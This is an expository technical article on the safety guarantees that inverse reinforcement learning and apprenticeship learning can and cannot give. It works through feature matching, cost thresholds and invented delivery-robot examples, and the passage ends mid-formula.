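# Safety guarantees in inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning

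## What does a learner take from an expert, and what would make the result safe?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function under which observed behaviour is optimal or likely. Apprenticeship learning produces a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, that does about as well as an observed expert under the expert's unknown reward. Both start from demonstrations and are useful mainly where nobody can write down the objective. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. They could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently put numbers on those trade-offs.

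Experts also keep to limits, which can be as hard to write down as their goals. The learner observes only the expert's behaviour, so it knows neither the goals nor the limits. This makes it hard to find a certificate, which is a proof, from stated assumptions, that a policy is safe or exceeds the limits by no more than a stated amount.

### Rewards, features and feature expectations

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A reward function scores each state, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. If no reward exceeds 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), even over infinitely many steps.

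A feature is a number between 0 and 1 that records something about a state, such as whether the car has just hit another car. Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of feature values and w the unknown list of weights. They scale the weights so that their absolute values add up to at most 1. The expected discounted reward of a policy π then splits into two parts:

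E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted sum of each feature. It does not depend on the weights, so two policies with the same μ earn the same expected reward whatever weights the expert has. Much of the theory therefore uses μ and ignores individual actions.

Take a delivery robot with γ = 0.9 and two features (the robot and all its numbers are invented and come from none of the works cited). One feature is progress on deliveries. The other is 1 whenever the robot is in a restricted corridor and 0 elsewhere. Neither feature expectation can exceed 1/(1−0.9) = 10. Suppose that on one short run the robot cuts through the corridor, finishes its round and parks, after which both features stay at zero:

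| Step | Discount | Progress | In corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6561 | 1 | 0 |

The discounted progress is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.6561 ≈ 3.37, and the discounted corridor time is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. If the robot and the building behave identically every time, μ(π) is (3.37, 1.71); otherwise, this pair is a single sample. Suppose the robot avoids the corridor on half its runs, and on those runs makes progress only at steps 0, 2 and 4. Those runs give (2.47, 0), so μ(π) is the average of the two pairs, about (2.92, 0.86).

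In practice, the learner estimates the expert's μ by averaging over recorded runs in this way. Abbeel and Ng note that cutting off an endless run after log(ε(1−γ))/log γ steps adds an error of at most ε. For the robot, with ε = 0.1, that is 44 steps.

A mixture policy picks one of several policies at random at the start and follows it throughout. Its feature expectations are the average of those policies' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of picking each policy.

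### Copying, inferring and doing as well

The most direct way to use demonstrations is to copy the expert's actions. Behaviour cloning does this by supervised learning, fitting a map from states to actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its weakness with a robot that must cross a city quickly after watching an expert's routes. A robot that has learned to turn right at one junction has no guidance at a junction the expert never visited. Small errors make this worse, because each one can take the robot further from the demonstrated situations and make its next decision less reliable. This mismatch between training and deployment is called covariate shift.

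A reward function might transfer better to new situations. The same robot could learn that the expert favours roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, then plan new routes with those qualities. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell define the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The problem has no unique answer. Gammelli and colleagues point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration without explaining the expert's choices. Many less trivial rewards can fit equally well, so an algorithm needs another criterion for choosing among them.

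Apprenticeship learning needs only a policy that does about as well as the expert, who need not be optimal, and it can find one without determining the true reward. The usual method is feature matching, which finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. The policy's expected reward then differs from the expert's by at most ε. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does propose reward weights along the way, but they state that it need not recover the correct ones.

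The apprenticeship algorithm was compared with copying methods on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. One copying method repeated the expert's action in any state it had seen the expert visit and acted at random elsewhere. The apprenticeship algorithm approached the expert's performance with only a few recorded runs, far fewer than the copying methods needed.

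In their second experiment, one of the authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned from each. In the "nasty" style, the driver tried to hit as many other cars as possible. On a scale where the five lane features sum to one, the nasty driver scored 0.1167 on the collision feature and the learned policy scored 0.1332. By the standard of apprenticeship learning, this is a success. The method reproduces whatever expert behavior the features measure, and nothing in it distinguishes good conduct from bad. Any safety in the result has to come from an assumption about the expert or from a separate account of harm.

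### Costs and thresholds

That separate account usually takes the form of costs. A cost is a function that scores harm at each step, and its threshold is a limit on its expected discounted sum. A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process in which every acceptable policy must keep each of these sums at or below its threshold. A policy that does so is safe in expectation.

A cost with a threshold behaves differently from a negative reward. Suppose the robot's reward weights are 0.8 for progress and −0.2 for corridor time. Each unit of corridor time then reduces its reward by 0.2, and a quarter of a unit of progress offsets that, so nothing limits how long the robot will stay in the corridor if it has enough deliveries to make. A threshold on corridor time prevents this, because no amount of progress can offset exceeding it.

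*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies the case in which the learner knows neither the costs nor the thresholds. It assumes that each cost, like the reward in the older work, is a weighted sum of known features, so that a policy's expected cost is again a weighted sum of the entries of μ. With finitely many states and actions, this assumption loses no generality, because the features can be chosen so that μ counts the expected discounted visits to each state-action pair. The learner has demonstrations from several experts, who must all respect the same limits but may have different goals and need not be good at achieving them.

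For the delivery robot, let the cost be time in the restricted corridor and the threshold 2. Three experts have driven the robot, and the margin of each is the threshold minus that expert's own expected cost:

| Expert | Progress | Corridor time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| C | 7 | 2.0 | 0 |

All three experts are safe in expectation, though C is exactly at the limit. Their behavior could easily differ because they have different preferences. Under the reward weights (0.8, −0.2), C earns 5.2, A earns 4.5 and B earns 1.56. Under (0.2, −0.8), which would suit someone who dislikes the corridor, the order reverses, with B earning 0.24, A 0 and C −0.2.

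The learner receives the progress and corridor columns and may also receive an assurance that the experts are safe. It does not receive the margins, so it cannot determine that C has reached the limit, or even that the limit concerns the corridor. The rule could instead cap progress, since a robot moving quickly might bump into people. Lindner and colleagues therefore trust only policies whose feature expectations lie in the convex hull of the experts' feature expectations, which is the set of weighted averages of the points the experts have shown to be acceptable.

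### Four claims that share a word

"Safe" in this literature can mean at least four things, and a proof of one is often no proof of another.

Safety in expectation is the most common definition of safety in work on constrained decision processes. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute its popularity to convenience, because the expected cost has the same mathematical form as the expected reward and many of the same methods apply to both.

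A different claim, which Abbeel and Ng prove, is that the policy's reward is no worse than the expert's, usually up to some ε. This protects people only to the extent that the true reward penalises harm heavily enough and the expert avoids it. Suppose a robot policy had feature expectations (9, 4). Under the weights (0.8, −0.2) it would earn 6.4, comfortably more than expert A, but it would spend twice the permitted time in the corridor. A policy can also be safe without matching the expert's reward. A robot that never leaves its charging point has feature expectations (0, 0), so it is safe in expectation but earns much less than the expert.

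Engineers often want to bound the probability of reaching a bad state at any point in a run, say at 1%. Control theorists call this a joint chance constraint. It doesn't depend on how long a run spends in bad states, so a robot that strays into a forbidden area for one step counts the same as one that stays there all day.

The strictest requirement is that no run ever reaches a bad state, stated formally as "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. *Saute RL* (2022) adopts a related version that keeps the cumulative cost but requires each run to stay under the threshold almost surely, which the paper calls much stronger than a constraint on the average. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends almost-sure constraints to training, when an agent may still be trying things out. Wachi and colleagues note that such strictness usually lowers the reward.

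Some of these claims imply others. If no run reaches a bad state, the probability of reaching one is zero, and so is any expected cost that comes only from bad states. A bound on an average can also give a bound on a probability. Wachi and colleagues show that the chance of ever visiting a bad state is at most the expected number of visits, because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. If the expected number of visits is 0.01, the chance of ever visiting a bad state is therefore at most 1%.

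The count in that argument is undiscounted, however, while the robot's corridor time is discounted. A robot that enters the corridor for a single step on every run, at step 16, has a discounted corridor time of 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19. Expert B's corridor time of 0.2 therefore does not mean that B enters the corridor on at most a fifth of its runs.

Safety in expectation also does not imply that every run is safe. In another invented example, the robot follows a mixture policy. With probability 0.8 it stays out of the corridor for the whole run, and with probability 0.2 it starts in the corridor and never leaves. A run of the second kind has a discounted corridor time of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the expected corridor time is 0.2 × 10 = 2. This exactly meets the threshold, so the policy is safe in expectation, yet one run in five has a corridor time five times the threshold. Expert C also has an expected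 corridor time of 2.0, perhaps from a brief and careful passage on every run, so the corridor component of μ is the same for both.

A policy that only approximately matches an expert can narrowly fail the strictest safety requirement. In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, the careful demonstrator had a collision score of 0.0000, and the policy learned from that demonstration scored 0.0001. That policy would meet a requirement that expected collisions be low, but not a requirement that there be none.

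If the corridor itself counts as the bad state, the delivery robot cannot meet the strictest reading of safety by learning from experts A, B and C. All three have a positive corridor time, which means that some of their runs enter the corridor. A learner that takes its standard of conduct from them may be able to show that its expected corridor time stays within the experts' own limit, but it has no example of a policy that always stays out.

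## What does matching the expert's feature expectations guarantee?

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy that closely matches an expert's feature expectations earns almost the same reward as the expert. If the cost is also a weighted sum of the features, the policy incurs almost the same cost. It is then safe in expectation if the expert's cost was far enough below the threshold, but the learner usually cannot check whether it was.

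### How the algorithm finds a match

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needs the expert's feature expectations μ_E, a way to compute the feature expectations of any other policy, and a reinforcement learning method that finds an optimal policy for any given reward. It starts from an arbitrary policy and then repeats four steps:

1. Find the weights w, with Euclidean length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest gap. The gap t is the expert's reward minus the reward of the best of those policies.
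2. Stop if t is at most ε.
3. Otherwise, compute an optimal policy for the reward w·φ(s).
4. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add the policy to the list and return to step 1.

In symbols, with μ_j for the feature expectations of the j-th policy on the list, step 1 solves

t = max over ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 of min over j of w·(μ_E − μ_j)

This is the inverse reinforcement learning part of the method, since w is a guess at the expert's reward. A support vector machine does the same calculation to find the widest gap between two groups of points. Here the expert is on one side and the learner's policies are on the other. Abbeel and Ng call this gap a margin, but it is unrelated to the margin by which an expert's cost falls below a threshold.

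The gap t also equals the distance from μ_E to the nearest point in the convex hull of the policies' feature expectations. Every point in that hull gives the feature expectations of some mixture of those policies, so when t falls to ε, some mixture matches the expert's feature expectations to within ε.

Suppose the delivery robot learns from expert A, who has a progress of 6 and a corridor time of 1.5. The robot's first policy is to stay parked, which gives (0, 0). The search might then go as follows, again with invented numbers:

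| Round | Gap | Weights (progress, corridor) | New optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.18 | (0.97, 0.24) | hurries through the corridor: (9, 4) |
| 2 | 1.07 | (0.41, −0.91) | takes a detour: (5, 0) |
| 3 | 0 | none needed | stop |

The first weights reward corridor time, because A spends more time in the corridor than a parked robot does. The resulting policy spends too much time there, so the second weights penalise corridor time. After round 2, A's feature expectations lie inside the triangle formed by those of the three policies. A mixture policy that hurries with probability 0.375, takes the detour with probability 0.525 and stays parked with probability 0.1 has feature expectations of exactly (6, 1.5).

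Step 1 requires a quadratic programming solver. Abbeel and Ng also give a projection version that doesn't need one. It tracks a single mixture, draws a line from that mixture's feature expectations to those of the newest policy, and moves to the point on the line closest to μ_E. The next weights are μ_E minus that point, and the length of this difference is the new gap.

For the robot, the projection version's gaps are 6.18, 1.07 and 0.64, then 0.46 if the hurrying policy is optimal again in the next round. After that round, the parked policy still has a probability of 0.23 in the mixture, more than twice what the exact match requires. In Abbeel and Ng's comparison, averaged over 40 runs on their 128 by 128 grid, the projection version did slightly better, though the two versions converged at similar rates.

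### How many rounds it takes

With k features, Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after at most

n = O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1−γ)ε) ) )

rounds. Halving ε therefore raises the bound roughly fourfold.

The proof measures how much closer each round brings the mixture to the expert. The weights point from the current mixture towards μ_E, and the new policy is the one that goes furthest in that direction. The expert's own policy was among the options, so the new policy goes at least as far as the expert does. The line from the current mixture to the new policy must then pass closer to μ_E. While the distance is above ε, each round multiplies it by at most √(k/(k+(1−γ)²ε²)). The distance starts at no more than √k/(1−γ), the diagonal of the box that contains all feature expectations, and the bound follows. (The lemma in the paper has k in this factor where the final calculation has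 √k. The box's diagonal shows that √k is correct.)

These are worst-case numbers. For the robot, with k = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.3, the upper bound is about 17,000 rounds, but the invented search above finished in the third round.

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) tightened the bound in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*. They noticed that the projection version is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 algorithm that minimises a convex function over a convex set by solving a series of linear problems. Here, solving each linear problem means finding an optimal policy for the current weights. Known results about Frank–Wolfe remove the logarithmic factor, which reduces the robot's worst case to about 8,900 rounds.

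They also added "away steps", which take probability away from policies that the mixture does not need, such as the parked policy in the robot's search. The number of rounds then grows only with log(1/ε). In simulations of a 5 by 5 grid and a highway, averaged over ten runs each, the version with away steps converged faster. Its speed depends on a geometric property of the set of achievable feature expectations. Zahavy and colleagues leave bounding that property from the decision process to future work, so nobody could use their result to predict the number of rounds for a new problem. The missing bound matters for computing time but not for safety, since the stopping test establishes the match however long the search took.

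### Choosing a policy at the end

The algorithm returns a list of policies. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person could examine them and pick one that performs acceptably. The stopping test guarantees that, whatever the expert's true weights are, at least one policy on the list earns at least the expert's reward minus ε. Carathéodory's theorem implies that the person needs to examine at most k + 1 policies.

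This guarantee concerns only reward. If the expert's weights are (0.8, −0.2), the hurrying policy satisfies the guarantee even though it breaks the corridor limit. The list also contains the detour, which never enters the corridor but earns less than A. Someone who knew about the limit could reject the hurrying policy, but someone judging by deliveries alone would probably choose it.

The alternative is to use the mixture whose feature expectations are closest to μ_E. These are within ε of the expert's, so no human has to choose among the policies, but a mixture can be safe in expectation even when one of its policies is not. Zahavy and colleagues also cite a 2008 theorem of Syed, Bowling and Schapire for turning a mixture into a single randomised policy with the same feature expectations. In each state, the new policy chooses each action in proportion to the expected discounted number of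 times the mixture takes it there. The robot could then randomise at each step instead of picking one policy at the start of a run.

The version in Gammelli and colleagues' textbook returns the single policy on the list that best matches the expert, but the stopping test doesn't bound that policy's distance from the expert. In the robot's search, the best single match is the detour, which is 1.80 away from A even though the gap is zero. Anyone who uses one policy from the list should measure its distance from the expert before relying on a bound in ε.

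### The driving experiment

Abbeel and Ng's simulated car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and must sometimes leave the road to avoid a collision. Three of its five actions steer it into a lane, and the other two take it off the road to the left or right. Of the 15 features, five indicate the car's lane or side of the road and ten indicate the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. Abbeel and Ng estimated μ_E for each driving style from a single drive of 1,200 time steps. They ran the algorithm for 30 rounds on each style, then chose a policy by inspection.

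| Driving style | Expert's collision score | Learned policy's collision score | Distance on six features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.051 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.187 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.053 |
| Right lane nasty: drive off-road, return to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.037 |
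| Middle lane: ignore other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.006 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, is the Euclidean distance between the expert's and the learned policy's feature expectations. It covers only the six features whose values Abbeel and Ng publish, so the distance over all 15 could be larger.

The learned policies recognisably reproduced all five driving styles. The experimenters never specified a true reward, so they could not measure how much reward the policies earned. For the nice style, the algorithm sensibly gave collisions a negative weight and the right lane a positive one. Optimising inferred weights raises separate safety problems.

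The nasty style shows that the overall distance can be a poor measure of the difference in collisions. Most of the 0.187 distance comes from lane choice, since the learned policy spent 32% of its time in the middle lane, compared with 47% for the driver. The collision scores differ by only 0.017. The experiment gives some reason to think that close matches are achievable in 30 rounds, but it included no safety threshold for the policies.

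### From reward to cost

The proof that matching preserves reward takes one line. For a policy π whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

The first inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The second holds because the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so the length of w is also at most 1. Gammelli and colleagues give the same proof but require a match from every starting state. Abbeel and Ng average over starting states, so their version allows a policy to do worse than the expert from one starting state and make up for it from another.

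Nothing in this argument depends on w being a reward. Abbeel and Ng's paper has no costs or thresholds, and the following extension comes from none of the works cited, but it uses only their inequality. Let the cost be b·φ(s), so that a policy's expected cost is J(π) = b·μ(π), and let B be an upper bound on the length of b. Then

J(π) − J(π_E) = b·(μ(π) − μ_E) ≤ ‖b‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ Bε

A matching policy exceeds the expert's cost by at most Bε. If the threshold is ξ, the expert's margin is m = ξ − J(π_E), and the policy's cost is at most ξ − m + Bε. The policy is safe in expectation whenever Bε ≤ m. Otherwise, the bound guarantees only that its expected cost exceeds the threshold by no more than Bε − m. With several costs, Bε ≤ m must hold for each one.

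The robot's cost is its corridor time, so b = (0, 1) and B = 1. The threshold is 2.

| Expert | Margin | Highest corridor time if ε = 0.3 | Highest corridor time if ε = 0.6 | Largest ε that certifies exact safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| C | 0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 0 |

A policy that matches A within 0.3 has a corridor time of at most 1.8, so it is safe in expectation. A match within 0.6 allows a corridor time of up to 2.1, so the policy may still be safe, but the guarantee is only that it exceeds the threshold by at most 0.1. For C, matching within a positive ε, however small, does not guarantee that the policy stays within the threshold.

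These bounds are the best that ε alone can give. A policy at (6, 1.8) is 0.3 from A and has the highest corridor time that the bound allows. A policy at (6.3, 1.5) is just as far from A but spends no extra time in the corridor. A learner that has no information about which features are harmful can't rank these two errors, so its certificate has to allow for the worse one.

Changing the units of the cost doesn't affect the condition, because doubling b also doubles the threshold, the margin m and B. When B is the exact length of b, m/B is the distance from μ_E to the boundary between safe and unsafe feature expectations. The certificate then holds if a ball of radius ε around μ_E lies entirely on the safe side.

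However, B can be large. If there is one feature for every state-action pair and each pair's cost can range from 0 to 1, the length of b can reach the square root of the number of pairs. A 128 by 128 grid with four actions has 65,536 pairs, so B can be as high as 256, and a margin of 0.5 would require ε to be below 0.002. It is then better to measure the match by summing the absolute differences between the two policies' expected visits to each pair. Since no pair costs more than 1, the excess cost can't exceed that sum, however many pairs there are.

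A policy that visits each state-action pair exactly as often as the expert has the same expected cost as the expert, whatever the cost function is. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) relies on this fact and tries to match the expert's visits without first estimating the cost.

### Why a good expert may have no margin

We would expect a zero margin like C's from a skilled expert who could earn more reward by exceeding the threshold. Suppose an expert maximises its reward subject to a single threshold, and the threshold is binding, meaning that some policy that exceeds it would earn more. If the expert had a positive margin, it could follow that policy with a small probability and its own policy the rest of the time. This mixture would earn more than the expert's own policy, and with a small enough probability its cost would stay within the threshold. The expert's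 policy would then not be optimal, so an optimal expert must have zero margin. With several thresholds, the same argument shows that at least one margin must be zero.

If the reward weights are (0.8, −0.2), expert A fails this test. A earns 4.5, while the hurrying policy earns 6.4. By hurrying on a fifth of its runs, A could raise its average corridor time from 1.5 to exactly 2 and its reward to 4.88. A's margin must therefore come from either a lack of skill or different preferences. Expert C could not improve its reward this way if no policy makes more progress than C in the same corridor time or less.

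This puts the two purposes of the demonstrations in conflict. An expert who gets as much reward as the threshold allows is a good model of performance, but leaves no margin for copying errors. A learner that knows the cost function can avoid this problem by aiming slightly to the safer side of the expert. For example, when learning from C, it could target a corridor time of 1.9 and match that within 0.1. A learner that doesn't know the cost function can't do this, because it can't tell which side is safer.

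### Why the learner cannot compute the margin

The margin is ξ − b·μ_E, but the demonstrations show only μ_E. If the threshold for corridor time were 1.5 instead of 2, A could drive exactly the same way and have no margin.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates the difficulty with an example that has one state and two actions. A constraint allows the expert to choose the second action at most 75% of the time. The expert gets a reward of 2 for the second action and 0 for the first, plus a bonus for behaving randomly. Without the constraint, it would choose the second action about 88% of the time, so the constraint holds it at 75%. Raising the reward for the second action would not change its behaviour.

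In a variation that is not in the paper, another expert may choose the second action up to 90% of the time but gets a reward of only ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for it. This expert also chooses it 75% of the time, but by preference rather than because of the limit. Although its margin is 15 percentage points and the first expert's is zero, no number of demonstrations could distinguish them because they behave identically.

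Research on unknown constraints usually assumes that the expert stays within the limits. For example, *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) requires the expert's policy to be feasible, which implies only that the margin is at least zero. Without more information, an approximate match gives the weaker guarantee that the policy exceeds the threshold by at most Bε, and even this requires a value for B.

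Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that can measure the cost but doesn't know the threshold. An electric vehicle might have sensors for battery level and temperature but no record of the safe ranges. Shao et al. use the expert's own expected cost as the limit, which amounts to assuming a margin of zero. Any policy that keeps to this limit is safe in expectation if the expert is.

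Shao and colleagues' algorithms enforce the limit with a penalty that grows while the learner's cost exceeds the expert's. This pushes the cost down during training but doesn't guarantee that the final policy meets the limit. In simulated control tasks, they found that leading imitation methods copied cost-constrained behaviour poorly. Their best results came from a version that also tuned the penalty during training. These results suggest that ordinary imitation often can't match an expert's costs closely enough in practice, even when a perfect match would be safe.

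Exact safety from an approximate match therefore requires a lower bound on the margin from elsewhere. The people who supply the demonstrations might be able to state one if they know the limit and how far below it the expert stayed. Other experts' behaviour can also provide one if the learner knows the cost function. If all three of the robot's experts are safe and the learner knows that the limit is on corridor time, the threshold must be at least C's 2.0. A's margin is then at least 0.5, so any policy that matches A within 0.5 is safe in expectation. If the learner doesn't know that the limit is on corridor time, C's behaviour gives no such bound.

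## Why can the inferred reward produce an unsafe policy?

A policy that closely matches the expert's feature expectations has nearly the same cost as the expert. Inverse reinforcement learning also yields a reward function, which people often want more than the policy because they can optimise it again for another building or another set of deliveries. The bound on cost does not cover these new policies, and an inferred reward can have optimal policies that behave nothing like the expert.

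### Many rewards fit the same expert

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart et al. object that Abbeel and Ng gave no way to choose among the many rewards that make an expert's behavior optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere. Theorists call the set of these rewards the feasible set, an idea that *Reward Compatibility* (2025) traces to Ng and Russell (2000).

The delivery robot example shows how this ambiguity can become a safety problem. (The robot calculations in this section are again invented for illustration.) Suppose the robot can achieve only the parked policy at (0, 0), the detour at (5, 0), the hurrying policy at (9, 4) and mixtures of the three. Expert A, at (6, 1.5), lies strictly inside the triangle these points form. A is therefore optimal only when both weights are zero, because any other weights give at least one corner a higher reward. An optimiser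 given zero weights may return any policy, including the hurrying one, whose corridor time is twice the threshold.

Expert C, at (7, 2), lies halfway along the edge between the detour and the hurrying policy. The weights (0.5, −0.5) make C optimal, with a reward of 2.5. The only other weights that do so are positive multiples of these and zero. But the detour and the hurrying policy also earn 2.5, so the reward does not favour C over a policy that breaks the limit.

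### When every fitting reward permits an unsafe policy

Lindner and colleagues prove that such ties can be unavoidable. Their Proposition 1 states that in some constrained decision processes, every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could infer from an optimal expert has unsafe optimal policies. The proof needs only one state and two actions, with a discount factor of 0, so that only the first choice counts:

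| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cost | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Second cost | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

A policy that takes action 1 with probability p has expected costs of p and 1 − p. Both are at most 1/2 only if p = 1/2, so the only safe policy is to flip a fair coin, and a safe expert must do that.

An inferred reward must make the coin-flip policy optimal, so both actions must earn the same reward. If one action earned more, always taking it would beat the coin-flip. But when the rewards are equal, always taking action 1 and always taking action 2 are also optimal, and each of these policies has a cost of 1, which exceeds the threshold of 1/2.

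The coin-flip remains optimal, so an optimiser could still return it by luck. But every ordinary Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. Many solvers return such a policy, and any deterministic policy is unsafe here.

The problem also arises when there is more than one safe policy. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a version in which the first action earns 0, the second earns 1, and the agent may take the second at most 75% of the time. Infinitely many policies are safe, and the best takes the second action exactly 75% of the time. Without the limit, this policy is again optimal only if both actions earn the same reward, and then taking the second action every time is also optimal.

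A general argument, which neither paper gives, covers both cases. With finitely many states and actions, any policy has the same expected visits as some mixture of deterministic policies. If the expert is optimal for an inferred reward, every policy in that mixture must be optimal too, because the expert's reward is their average and none of them can exceed it. If the expert also has no margin, meaning its expected cost equals the safety threshold, and the policies in the mixture differ in cost, then at least one of them has a cost above the threshold. Every reward that fits the expert therefore has an unsafe optimal policy. This problem is most likely with skilled experts, who often have no margin.

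### One penalty for two tasks

When several experts work on different tasks under the same limits, there may be no single penalty that a learner could infer and add to the reward of any new task to represent those limits. Lindner and colleagues' Proposition 2 shows that this is true even when the learner knows every task's reward.

Both tasks use the same state, actions and costs. The first gives both actions a reward of 1, while the second gives action 1 a reward of 0 and action 2 a reward of 1. The coin-flip is the only safe policy, so it is the best safe policy for both tasks. For the coin-flip to be optimal in the first task without limits, the penalty must be the same for both actions. For it to be optimal in the second, the penalty on action 2 must be exactly 1 larger than the penalty on action 1, so no single penalty works for both tasks.

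If a learner infers the penalty (0, −1) from the second task and applies it to the first, the rewards become (1, 0). Always taking action 1 is then the only optimal policy, so a solver cannot choose a safer one by breaking ties.

Lagrange multipliers explain why the penalty has to change. A multiplier is a price on each unit of cost. At the right price, a policy gains nothing by exceeding the threshold, and the constrained problem turns into an ordinary one with the reward

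r(s, a) − λ₁c₁(s, a) − … − λₙcₙ(s, a)

where cⱼ is the j-th cost and λⱼ its price. The price reflects how much extra reward the agent could earn if someone relaxed the threshold slightly, and this depends on the task.

For the delivery robot, moving along the edge from the detour towards the hurrying policy brings one more unit of progress for each extra unit of corridor time. Under the weights (0.8, −0.2), that trade is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the price is 0.6. Other tasks need other prices:

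| Task's weights | Correct price | Optimal policy at a price of 0.6 | Corridor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.2) | 0.6 | Detour, C and hurrying tie | 0 to 4 |
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | Hurrying | 4 |
| (0.5, −0.2) | 0.3 | Detour | 0 |

When the task makes progress more valuable, the old penalty is too small and the robot breaks the limit. When progress matters less, the penalty is too large, so the robot stays out of the corridor and earns 0.6 less than it could have earned safely. In Lindner and colleagues' driving simulation, inferred penalties led to many more violations after the task changed. They think this was likely because the penalties were no longer the right size.

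A penalty above 1 would keep the robot out of the corridor for every task whose weights add up to at most 1 in absolute value. Someone who knows that corridor time is the quantity to limit, and who can accept losing some deliveries, might reasonably choose such a penalty. This approach doesn't work in the coin-flip example, where each action has its own limit and discouraging one encourages the other.

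### Why the matching certificate survives

Lindner and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning alone "cannot guarantee safety", yet a policy that exactly matches a safe expert is safe in expectation. These claims are compatible because the first is about the reward the algorithm infers and the second is about the policy it learns.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can be run by hand on the coin-flip, with one feature for each action. The expert's feature expectations are (0.5, 0.5). If the first policy always takes action 1, its feature expectations are (1, 0), a distance of 0.71 from the expert's. The next reward weights favour action 2, so the new optimal policy always takes action 2 and has feature expectations (0, 1). An equal mixture of these two policies matches the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops.

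That mixture is safe in expectation, but either policy alone has a cost of twice its threshold, so a person who picks one from the list gets an unsafe policy. The inferred reward does not identify a safe policy either, because the expert is optimal only if the two actions have equal weights, and equal weights make every policy optimal.

Propositions 1 and 2 therefore apply to someone who keeps the reward but discards the matching policy and optimises a new one. The certificate for the mixture still holds, up to the error in the match. Here the expert is exactly at both cost limits, so any inexact match exceeds one of them, by at most ε. But the certificate is of little help to someone who wants to use the reward for a new task.

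### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey remove the ambiguity about behaviour by choosing, from all the distributions over runs that match the expert's feature expectations, the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is defined as −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ and is largest when all the probabilities pᵢ are equal. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a run is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so runs with equal rewards are equally likely and runs with higher rewards are more likely.

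The method keeps the older guarantee that the learner earns nearly as much reward as the expert, even when the data cannot determine the expert's reward function. Ziebart and colleagues used it to learn route preferences from GPS records of over 100,000 miles of driving by Pittsburgh taxis.

In the coin-flip example, a maximum-entropy learner returns the safe policy. When both actions have reward w, it chooses action 1 with probability eʷ/(eʷ + eʷ) = 1/2. These equal rewards leave an ordinary optimiser indifferent between policies, but the maximum-entropy learner has a single solution because it splits probability evenly between tied actions. This check is not in the paper.

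*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a more general result for agents that maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, or minus any other strictly convex penalty on the policy. For such an agent, each reward has exactly one optimal pattern of visits to states and actions. If the expert is optimal for at least one reward in the learner's chosen class, optimising any inferred reward reproduces the expert's visits, and therefore the expert's costs.

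This rescue depends on using the same bonus again. Take the expert from the previous section who earned 2 for the second action, plus an entropy bonus, and could take it at most 75% of the time. A learner that ignores the limit infers that the second action is worth ln 3 ≈ 1.10 more than the first. If β is the size of the bonus, the resulting policy takes the second action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−1.10/β))

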